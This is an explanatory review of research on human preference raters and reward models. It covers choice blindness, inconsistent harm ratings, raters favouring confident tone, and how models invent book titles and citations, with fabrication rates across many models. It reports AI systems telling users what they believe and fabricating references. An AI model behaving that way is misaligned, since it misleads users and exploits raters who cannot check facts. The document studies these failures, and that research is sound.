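In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their recorded preference. Fifty people from the crowdwork site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed them an answer, presented it as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. On four of these pages, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had previously found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

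One participant read two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer himself as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

Ordinary rating platforms don't swap answers, and participants cast their original votes before the swaps, so the result doesn't show that 91% of raters' votes are meaningless. Wu's page also displayed only one answer, whereas professional platforms often keep both in view, which should make a swap easier to spot. Some participants noticed more than they reported. Nine who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire at the end.

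In 69 of the 200 cases, participants' written justifications matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they still remembered something about it. In 42 cases, the justifications matched the answer that had been swapped in, so people gave specific reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Another 71 were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". A second contractor who reviews a rating by reading its justification may therefore learn little about why the first contractor gave it.

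Wu then measured how much wrong votes harm a reward model. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two small reward models on the result. Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Wu also recorded the margin, or how much higher the preferred answer scores on average.

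The margin halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were swapped for one with 2 billion. Accuracy was far less sensitive, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 with 30%, so a developer who watched only accuracy could overlook a serious loss of signal. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping the 30% with the narrowest nearly destroyed it. The swaps were in addition to any errors already in HH-RLHF, and Wu cautions that the much larger reward models in commercial use may tolerate more wrong labels.

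Randomly swapping raters' votes simulates careless raters well, but not raters who share a blind spot. Careless errors are random, so they shrink the reward model's margin between two answers towards zero. If most raters prefer lists that include invented novels, they make the same error, and the reward model can learn the wrong preference with a wide margin.

### Raters who contradict themselves

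Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who scored the same thing differently. One of their datasets, PRISM (unrelated to the 2026 paper of that name), contains people's scores for chatbot answers. One rater saw the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated.

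In their other dataset, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same rater's scores differed by more than 30 points in about 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Such contradictions don't cancel out over many raters, because the less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Developers couldn't easily have avoided hiring inconsistent raters, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

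It's less clear that the remaining raters were right. Part of the link may come from the scale itself, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They accept that many comparisons between answers of clearly different quality probably capture real preferences.

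Harm ratings also depend partly on the rater's values, whereas whether a novel exists is a matter of fact, so the 18.6% doesn't estimate how often raters get facts wrong. Repeating a question would help to find raters who guess about facts, because their answers should vary, but it wouldn't find a rater who approves the same invented title both times.

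## Which errors raters notice, and how tone changes their judgement

Raters can see from the request and the answer when a chatbot changes the subject, refuses a reasonable request, repeats itself or lists four items when asked for five. Other errors, such as an invented novel or a wrong publication date, look like correct statements until someone looks them up. This difference explains most of what researchers have found about which errors raters catch.

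Whether a rater can spot an error without looking it up depends partly on what the rater already knows. If a sentence calls Justin Trudeau the prime minister of Japan, a rater who follows the news will see the mistake, but other raters would have to check.

### Ten errors and two groups of raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well a single quality score reflects ten types of error. Only the last type on their list can require information that isn't on the rater's screen.

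| Error type | Question for the rater | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Is the answer unsafe or likely to offend? | The answer |
| Fluency | Does it have grammar or spelling mistakes? | The answer |
| Scope | Does the chatbot act like a person, or offer to do things it can't? | The answer |
| Repetition | Does it repeat itself? | The answer |
| Contradiction | Does it contradict itself? | The answer |
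| Refusal | Does it decline a reasonable request? | The request and the answer |
| Formatting | Does it break a format or length requirement? | The request and the answer |
| Relevance | Does it go off topic? | The request and the answer |
| Inconsistency | Does it misreport something in the request? | A close comparison of the two |
| Factuality | Is anything in it false? | Prior knowledge or a search |

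One group of people from Prolific marked whether each answer contained each type of error on a list. A different group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. When people checked for the listed errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list.

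The 900 answers came from four models with 6 to 52 billion parameters and from human writers. Each responded to a request to summarise a news article, write a product description from a specification, or explain how to do something.

To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers sometimes inserted an answer that the same model had written for a different request. Participants scored it below the other answer on the screen more than 97% of the time. So people almost always notice when an answer is entirely off-topic, although one stray item in a list is harder to spot.

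Participants were also biased against the inserted answers, marking them as less factual and more self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on what the user asked, and the instructions told participants to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of an answer, which then affects their other judgements of it. If so, an obvious error can lead raters to suspect others that aren't there, and they can be less alert to real errors when an answer looks tidy.

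Agreement between participants varied with the type of error. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal. (These figures aren't comparable with InstructGPT's 73%, which makes no correction for chance.)

The researchers then used one group's error marks to predict the other group's overall scores. In simplified form, the model was

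$$\text{score} \approx b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

where $b$ is the score of an answer without errors, $e_k$ is 1 if participants marked error $k$ and 0 if they didn't, and $w_k$ is the number of points that error costs. The fitting method, called Lasso, sets weak weights to zero. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusal cost the most, while factuality and inconsistency cost much less. The four errors with no weight each occurred in under 1% of answers, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to, say, harmful answers.

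Factuality's low weight has at least three possible explanations. The people who gave overall scores may not have noticed the false statements. The error group had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the scoring group's instructions didn't mention checking. The scorers may also have noticed the false statements and not minded much. Or the error marks may have been too noisy to predict anything well, which would shrink the weight even if the scorers cared about factuality. The first explanation seems most likely to be the main one, because inconsistency, the other error that takes work to find, also had a low weight.

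The marks were unreliable to some degree. Participants reported factual errors in 8.3% of the answers written by people, more than for any of the four models (4.2% to 6.9%). They also worked quickly, which left little time for searching, regardless of their instructions. The study paid 60 pence to check a pair of answers for errors, and the median participant earned over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair.

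### Claims that a reader can't judge

*Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rating form called Scarecrow, which separates errors readers can see in the text from errors they have to look something up to catch. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, read paragraphs that continued the first sentence of a news article. The paragraphs came from GPT-3, smaller models or the original article, and the workers didn't know which. They highlighted each problem, gave it one of ten labels, rated its severity and explained it in their own words.

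Two of the labels concern facts. "Encyclopedic" is for a claim the worker knows to be false, and "Needs Google" is for a claim the worker would have to look up, such as the existence of an artist named Jose Celana in Pensacola, Florida. The researchers told workers not to look these claims up, because the task was to classify problems rather than check facts. "Needs Google" therefore lets raters record that they can't tell whether a claim is true, which most preference formats don't allow.

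In random samples of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, each read by about ten workers, the workers used "Needs Google", the label for claims they couldn't judge without looking them up, 483 times on average. They used "Off-Prompt", the label for text that strays from or contradicts the opening sentence, 167 times, and "Encyclopedic", the label for claims they recognised as false, only 14 times. They marked about 36 claims they couldn't judge for every one they recognised as false.

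Workers used the "Needs Google" label, which marks claims they couldn't verify without looking them up, most on paragraphs from real news articles, which are full of names, dates and job titles. A rater who marked answers down for every such claim would therefore penalise competent journalism most.

Dou and colleagues also measured how much a single worker catches by comparing each person's marks with those of the other nine who read the same paragraph. A single worker marked 35% of the words that any of the others called redundant and 31% of those they called off-topic, but only 3% of those in claims that others knew to be false. Readers need only the paragraph to notice that it repeats itself, but they have to know the relevant fact to notice that a claim is wrong, and different readers probably know different facts.

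These figures are low even for visible errors. A developer who relies on one rater per comparison, as InstructGPT's developers mostly did, will miss many of them. The workers' marks for off-topic text were dependable, though. When one worker marked words as off-topic, someone else gave 88% of those words the same mark. For claims a worker thought they knew to be false, the figure was 22%.

Raters' error marks became less reliable as the writing improved, because people asked to find faults report imaginary ones when there are few real ones. One of the researchers reread a sample of 160 marked errors from the news articles and from GPT-3's best paragraphs. The team estimated from this sample that 48% of the errors marked in GPT-3's text were genuine, compared with 9% in the articles.

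These models are old, and the version of GPT-3 tested here was a base model that often drifted off topic. In Hosking's experiment, participants marked only 2% to 7% of the models' answers as off-topic. As visible errors become rarer, lookup errors probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors, so raters can improve answers less by catching the errors that are easiest to notice.

### Warnings and search results

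In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested with 419 people whether a warning helps raters catch false statements. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a correct one, one with subtle fabrications and one with obvious ones. One question asked what colour the sun is when seen from space. The correct answer was white, the subtly false one was pale violet, and the obviously false one was a brilliant neon green, with mention of a secret of the world's space agencies. Each participant rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind. Half of the participants saw a warning with each answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

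| Kind of answer | Detected without a warning | Detected with a warning | Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly false | 25.3% | 31.8% | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 48.4% | 57.4% | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Correct | – | – | 3.98 | 4.00 |

The warning helped, and it didn't make people distrust correct answers. But participants who saw it still missed about two thirds of the subtle fabrications. A warning prompts people to look harder at the page, and a well-made fabrication doesn't look wrong on the page. (The difference between the two kinds of false answer is partly built in, since the researchers asked for one kind to be noticeable.)

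Participants could also click "like" or "dislike", as chatbot users can. They liked 71% of correct answers, 52% of subtly false ones and 34% of obviously false ones. The warning increased dislikes of false answers but had no significant effect on likes. A developer who learned only from likes would rank the three kinds of answer correctly on average, but would get a weak signal against subtle errors.

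When asked how they had recognised false answers, 71% of participants mentioned claims that nobody could verify, 58% mentioned faulty logic and 58% mentioned a lack of common sense. The last two are visible in the answer itself. Similarly, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a survey in which 58% of people who had come across hallucinations recognised them by their poor quality. However, people can only report the fabrications they noticed, so a survey like this leaves out the well-written ones they believed.

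*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 560 people rated the accuracy of correct, slightly false and very false answers. Some saw no search results, some saw a fixed set supplied with the answer, and some ran their own searches. Seeing either kind of search results led people to rate false answers as less accurate. Only those who ran their own searches also rated correct answers as more accurate, and they were more confident in their ratings.

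That last result matters for rating because a rater should distrust fabricated novels in a list and also come to trust the real but obscure ones. A warning gives the rater no reason to trust the real ones.

### Answers that sound sure

Hosking and colleagues suspected that people judge factual accuracy partly by tone, so they ran a second experiment with the same three kinds of request. They gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two further instructions asked for simple or complex language. One group of participants gave overall scores, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

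This time the researchers needed to know how many errors the answers contained, because changing the tone might also change the facts. They carefully annotated 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers with each kind of error, first according to the participants and then the researchers. It leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the model had to sound uncertain.

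| Tone | Factual error | Misreports the request | Off-topic | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3 / 20.3 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 6.3 / 10.2 | 3.2 / 5.1 |
| Uncertain | 7.1 / 12.5 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 / 24.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 1.2 / 10.5 |

When answers were written with no instruction about tone, participants reported factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did, although their instructions told them to look facts up. They reported these errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers when the tone was authoritative, and more than half as often when it was uncertain. Participants came much closer to the researchers on off-topic answers, as we would expect if raters notice errors they can see in the answer more readily than errors they have to look up.

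The distinction doesn't explain everything in the table. Repetition is easy to see, yet in authoritative answers the participants reported it about a ninth as often as the researchers did. They also missed most of the places where an answer misreported the request, which they could have found by rereading. A confident tone seems to make people read less critically in general, so they overlook some visible errors as well as hidden ones.

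Complex language had less effect. Participants reported factual errors in 5.1% of simply worded answers and 4.4% of complex ones. The researchers also found more errors in the simple answers (25.0% against 18.6%).

With 300 answers split across five versions, each version has about 60, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. That is too small to show that telling a model to sound authoritative makes it less accurate. The evidence that tone affected participants is stronger, because the effect also appeared when the researchers ignored the hidden instructions and grouped answers by the assertiveness ratings people had given them.

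More assertive answers also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match), as did more complex ones (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that these correlations don't show what causes them. People may like an answer because it sounds sure, or think it sounds sure because it is good. Assertiveness can also differ when quality doesn't, as answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than equally good answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat.

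The main weakness of the second experiment is that the researchers expected tone to bias people and also made the annotations used as the standard of accuracy, which they acknowledge weren't strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023. None of the three kinds of request resembles asking for a list of books, though a how-to question comes closest because the user supplies no text to check the answer against.

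### Hedging costs more than certainty gains

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a similar bias in four datasets of preference comparisons that developers use to train reward models. (This is a different Zhou from the one behind LIMA.) They searched the text for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure", and counted how often each kind appeared in the preferred and the rejected answers.

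Hedges appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones, so an answer containing a hedge was preferred about 47% of the time. This disadvantage was small but statistically significant. Phrases of certainty were also less common in preferred answers (2.72%) than in rejected ones (2.95%).

In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers (such as those with "I'm not sure") 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than answers with a phrase of certainty (such as "I'm certain"). But they also chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with a phrase of certainty. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

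This need not contradict Hosking's finding that people favour assertive answers, because the two studies measured different things. Zhou counted explicit phrases, while Hosking's participants judged the tone of a whole answer. An answer can sound assertive without any such phrase, as "Nouakchott is the capital of Mauritania" does.

Another of Zhou's experiments supports this explanation. Twenty-five people saw difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's". They decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on the reply about 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and about equally often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Readers already take a statement without a hedge as confident,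 so adding "I'm certain" makes little difference.

Hosking's overall scores were lopsided in the same way. Instructions to sound authoritative raised them slightly, while instructions to sound uncertain produced the lowest scores. Both studies are consistent with the simple explanation that people treat plain, fluent prose as confident and mark answers down for departing from it.

It is less clear that people object to the hedge itself. Answering in the uncertain tone, Command 52B responded to a question about how to make sloe gin by saying it didn't know much about it and describing how to make ordinary gin. A rater may score that reply poorly just because it lacks the recipe. The preference datasets have the same problem, since a model may hedge most when its answer is least useful. Zhou's test avoids this by showing only opening words and no answer, but it measured whether people would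 rely on a reply. Someone may sensibly check a hedged answer without thinking it a bad one.

What developers should do depends on why raters dislike hedged answers. If raters dislike the hedges themselves, developers could teach them to value well-placed ones, and Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to be aware of the bias. Such training would achieve less if raters dislike the missing content, because an answer that admits ignorance does give the user less information.

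### Answers that agree with the user

Raters can also reward what researchers call sycophancy, which is telling users what they already believe. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote requests in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each request, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that convincingly agreed.

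The researchers deliberately gave the crowdworkers no internet access or other way to check facts, to imitate a rater who judges answers outside their expertise. The crowdworkers also didn't hold the misconception themselves, at least not by design, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the flattery.

Raters usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The researchers defined difficulty by the probability the chatbot Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. Since the rater and the user were different people, the raters' errors had less to do with vanity than with how hard it is to tell a good argument for a falsehood from a good argument for the truth. The experiment therefore tests for lookup errors as well as sycophancy.

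The test was severe because a model generated 4,096 answers agreeing with each misconception, and a reward model picked the most convincing one. Everyday sycophantic answers should be easier to reject. But the setup isn't far-fetched, because training a chatbot on a reward model's scores also selects for answers that score well.

Sharma and colleagues also examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the chance that raters preferred an answer. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that helped an answer most, and truthfulness also helped. Nobody checked the facts behind GPT-4's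 truthfulness labels, so an invented reference that GPT-4 failed to detect would have counted as truthful.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF and two other datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. Raters are right to prefer agreement when the user is correct, so an analysis that counts every agreement as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem.

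A request for five novels about beekeepers contains no belief to agree with, but the user might add that they loved a beekeeper novel and give a title that doesn't exist. An answer that praises the book and recommends five more reads better than one that questions whether the book exists, and a rater who doesn't look up the title has no reason to prefer the correction.

### When people know which answer is false

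These experiments don't show whether raters would reject false statements if they knew they were false. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested this in *Fool Me, Fool Me* by telling people what was false. Their four experiments had 300 participants in total.

In one experiment, people compared two versions of the same ChatGPT answer. One version had true statements in bold and underlined and false statements crossed out in grey, while the other had no marking. Participants preferred the unmarked version in 60.1% of 370 choices. In a second experiment, participants chose a version and then had to say whether a particular sentence was true while seeing only that version. If they were wrong, they had to wait 30 seconds. The preference for unmarked text fell to 51%, which is indistinguishable from an even split.

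Both versions contained the same false statements, and anyone who had just seen them side by side already knew which ones they were, so this doesn't show that people prefer falsehoods. Participants said that the unmarked version looked neater and that the marked one made fact-checking easier. When their own task required checking facts, more of them chose the marked version.

The questions in the other two experiments were about events too recent for ChatGPT to have information on. One answer included a caveat that ChatGPT might lack the information, and the other was confident but false. Although the instructions explained this in advance, participants still preferred the false answer in 69.6% of 355 choices, and in 68.3% of 400 choices when they also had to judge whether a sentence was true. Of those who chose the false answer in the last experiment, 85% then judged the sentence correctly,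 so most of them hadn't been fooled.

It is hard to say what these participants were thinking, but some may have judged only which response looked more like an answer. They earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work and had no stake in the events. In their written feedback, they rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance.

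The significance tests also treat each person's five choices as if five different people had made them, which overstates the certainty. A breakdown of the third experiment by gender assigns the 247 majority choices to the honest answer instead of the false one. This is probably a labelling slip, because the main text and the fourth experiment both indicate the opposite, but it makes the result less reliable than its size implies. The result suggests that giving raters the facts may not be enough unless the instructions also tell them how heavily to penalise a false answer, but it doesn't show that 70% of raters knowingly reward falsehoods.

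### How the three lists would fare

These findings let us predict how a rater who doesn't search would judge the three answers about beekeeper novels. Using Hosking's checklist, the rater would mark a relevance error in answer A, because one of its five books is about a whaling voyage, and a formatting error in answer C, because it lists three books when the user asked for five. The rater would mark no errors in answer B, which lists five books that all suit the request and states every title plainly.

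The overall scores would probably favour B even more than the checklist does. Every statement in A is true, but the whaling novel might make the rater doubt the other four books, as the inserted answers did in Hosking's experiment. C ends with a hedge, and the rater may also see the whole answer as a partial refusal, the error that lowered scores the most. C wouldn't count as a refusal under Hosking's instructions, which exempted poor attempts at a reasonable request, but raters who give only an overall score don't have to follow that definition. It is harder to predict whether A would beat C, because A offers one more usable book but has the more jarring fault.

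A rater who searches for all the titles would presumably mark B down, though the *Fool Me, Fool Me* results are a reason not to assume so. The rater might then reasonably put A first, because it has the most real novels about beekeepers.

C is also consistent with Zhou and colleagues' advice to chatbot developers that a model should use plain statements only when it is confident and hedge when it isn't. C states three titles plainly and expresses doubt only about whether there are others. The sentence expressing that doubt helps the user judge how far to trust the list, but it is also the one most likely to make C lose the comparison.

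## Why invented titles and references pass

The invented novel titles in answer B look like the real ones because a model writes both the same way, choosing each token according to patterns in its training text.

### How a model comes to write a title that doesn't exist

Most books in the training text come with a title and an author, so a model is trained on a huge number of examples of how the two go together, and on plenty of the words common in titles of novels about bees or country life. But a particular minor novel may appear on only a few pages. If the model can't produce enough real titles for a list, it may combine typical words into a convincing new one.

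Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this would happen even if the training text contained no errors. They compare two tasks: generating valid statements, and telling valid statements from invalid ones. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can also serve as a test of validity, which passes any statement whose probability is above a threshold. If the test makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many invalid statements. Roughly,

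$$\text{error rate when generating} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when classifying}$$

A model makes few spelling mistakes because spelling follows rules it can learn from examples. But if it has never encountered someone's birthday, it has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. For facts like these, a base model's error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because the number that appear once is a good guide to how many never appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result assumes that the model's probabilities fit the training text fairly well, and it doesn't apply to a model that always replies "I don't know".

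A book title seems to combine the two cases. Its form follows rules, as spelling does, but which titles exist is closer to an arbitrary fact. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", while DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, university and year. All three titles were wrong, though each would suit a computer scientist who studies machine learning.

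*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) found that many invented titles combined several existing ones. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, when asked three times who wrote it, named Hillier and Lieberman each time. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so a rater who recognised their names would have more reason to trust the false title. More often, a model named the same authors each time for a real work but different authors each time for an invented one, which suggests that it had no particular book to recall in that case.

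References to rarely cited works are the most likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's references to computer science papers were more accurate for papers with more citations, and almost word for word above about 1,000 citations. The prompt gave the model no way to decline, so the experiment measured what it could recall, not how often it would guess if it could decline.

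Asking a model about a work that doesn't exist can be safer than asking about an obscure real one. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about fictitious papers and artworks and about obscure real ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the fictitious items. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure work leaves enough trace in the training text to encourage a guess, but too little to make the guess reliable. The same probably applies to novels about beekeepers, since a model has only a little material on them.

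### What full checking would take

An invented novel fits the request because the model generated it to do so. The rater also can't spot it by comparing it with the other entries, because the real novels are probably just as unfamiliar. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) similarly describes invented academic references as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly impossible to tell from real ones without a separate check.

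Each title needs its own search, because finding one novel in a library catalogue says nothing about the next. Suppose that a rater has ten minutes for a task and needs two minutes per search. Checking one list of five novels takes

$$5 \times 2 = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

which uses up the whole task before the rater has judged anything else. Comparing two such lists would take 20 minutes of searching.

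If a rater checks only some of the titles, chosen at random, their chance of finding an invented novel depends on how many invented novels the list contains.

| Titles checked | Time spent | Chance if two of five are invented | Chance if one of five is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 minutes | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 6 minutes | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | 8 minutes | 100% | 80% |
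| 5 | 10 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Spot checks therefore work fairly well on a list like answer B, but less well on a better model's list with a single invented title. They also rely on every search giving the right answer. Two minutes is probably more than enough to find a real novel, which may appear in the first result, but too short to rule out an invented one, because the rater has to try other catalogues and spellings before giving up.

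Even then, failing to find a novel doesn't prove that it doesn't exist. It may be out of print, self-published, translated under another title or missing from the catalogue. If $f$ is the share of titles that are invented and $m$ is the chance that a search misses a real one, then

$$P(\text{invented} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,m}$$

Suppose searches miss one real novel in ten. If 40% of titles are invented, as in answer B, a title the rater can't find has an 87% chance of being invented. If only 5% are invented, the chance falls to 34%. As models invent fewer titles, a failed search becomes weaker evidence that a title is invented, and a rater who marks down every title they can't find will increasingly penalise real but obscure books.

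Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *GhostCite* when they searched published research for invented references. Their software checked 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530 that it couldn't match to a known title. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. They found that 1,301 (51%) were real academic works and another 490 were websites, code repositories and similar sources. Only 603 remained untraceable. The other 136 had wrong details, such as a paper by Kenny and Keane whose title someone had shortened so much that searches of two major databases found nothing.

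Finding a record doesn't prove that a reference is real either. Xu and colleagues classed one reference, to a paper on detecting tampered computer chips, as untraceable even though it appears in Google Scholar. It is listed there only because other papers cite it. Xu and colleagues found no copy of the paper anywhere, and its volume and page numbers don't match the journal's. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, therefore counted a reference as invented only if repeated searches found no valid record and it contained details that the auditors could show to be false. A second reviewer also checked the references that the first couldn't find. A rater with ten minutes can't check references this thoroughly.

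### Rates without web search

The first measurements date from 2023. Walters and Wilder, whose study *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites, had ChatGPT write 84 short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references. Agrawal and colleagues asked each of several models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a title as invented if an exact search on Bing found nothing. (Four experts who checked a sample by hand agreed with at least 99% of these verdicts.)

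Two studies from 2026 cover many more models. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10 to 30 references in various computer science fields. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it.

| Study | Models | Share of references or responses with an invented work |
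|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 18% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 60% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4 | 47% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 models, released 2024–2025 | 14% to 95% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models, released 2023–2026 | 10% to 98% |

The two results for GPT-4 show how much the rate depends on the request, so comparing figures from different studies doesn't reveal a trend. Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect when they switched on web search in some runs. But they warn that their settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so their figures are best read as describing models without search.

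Topaz and colleagues compared models on the same passages, which gives a better idea of progress. Across all 26 models, 55% of responses named a paper that didn't exist. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%, and only 32% of their responses were correct in every detail. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 passages had originally contained an invented reference, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name.

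Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. When it did give one, the reference was invented 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%. Which model looks better depends on whether the user would rather have no reference or a false one, as with answers B and C.

Checking only the title would also have missed many mistakes. When models named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right 97% of the time but the full list of authors right only 52% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the other names were made up.

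Models can also give users more invented references without becoming less accurate. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares four pairs of older and newer open models, from 2025 and 2026, without internet access. The newer models cited far more works, so the number of invented references per response rose in every pair, even where the invented share did not. The paper's proposed explanation is that developers now train models to search for sources and reward them for citing what they find, so without a search tool the models keep citing and fill in the references themselves. Like the argument about example answers, this conjecture implies that training teaches models to write answers that look well supported more reliably than it gives them facts and sources to support those answers.

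### Rates with web search

A search tool lets a model copy a reference from a page instead of generating it from memory. This helps a great deal, but some references still don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work. The researchers looked these up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted as invented any it had never stored. By that measure, 3% to 13% of all the addresses were invented.

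The archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed. A real article can also be cited with a false address. Google's research agent invented 13.3% of its addresses, while OpenAI's similar product invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't confirm this from outside.

Chatbots may also cite a real source that doesn't support their claim, and search does little to solve this problem. Fan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that correctly cited the paper introducing SimpleQA, a set of test questions, but claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. In fact, the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

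Their benchmark measures the two failures separately. The table gives results for questions about research papers, as a percentage of the claims checked. The last column is the overall failure rate minus the rate of bad references.

| Model | Reference doesn't exist or has wrong details | Reference is correct but doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
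| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

With search, both models gave far fewer bad references. But GPT-5.2 cited real papers for claims they didn't support about as often as before, while Claude did so half as often. Fan and colleagues think the kind of source may explain the difference. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Claude cited more encyclopedias.

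Raters need more time to catch an unsupported claim than an invented title, because they have to find the source and read it. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten responses. The checks took around ten hours, or up to five minutes per claim, and the two agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a claim was supported. As search improves chatbots' references, a rater who only confirms that each source exists will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

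### Newspapers, courts and conferences

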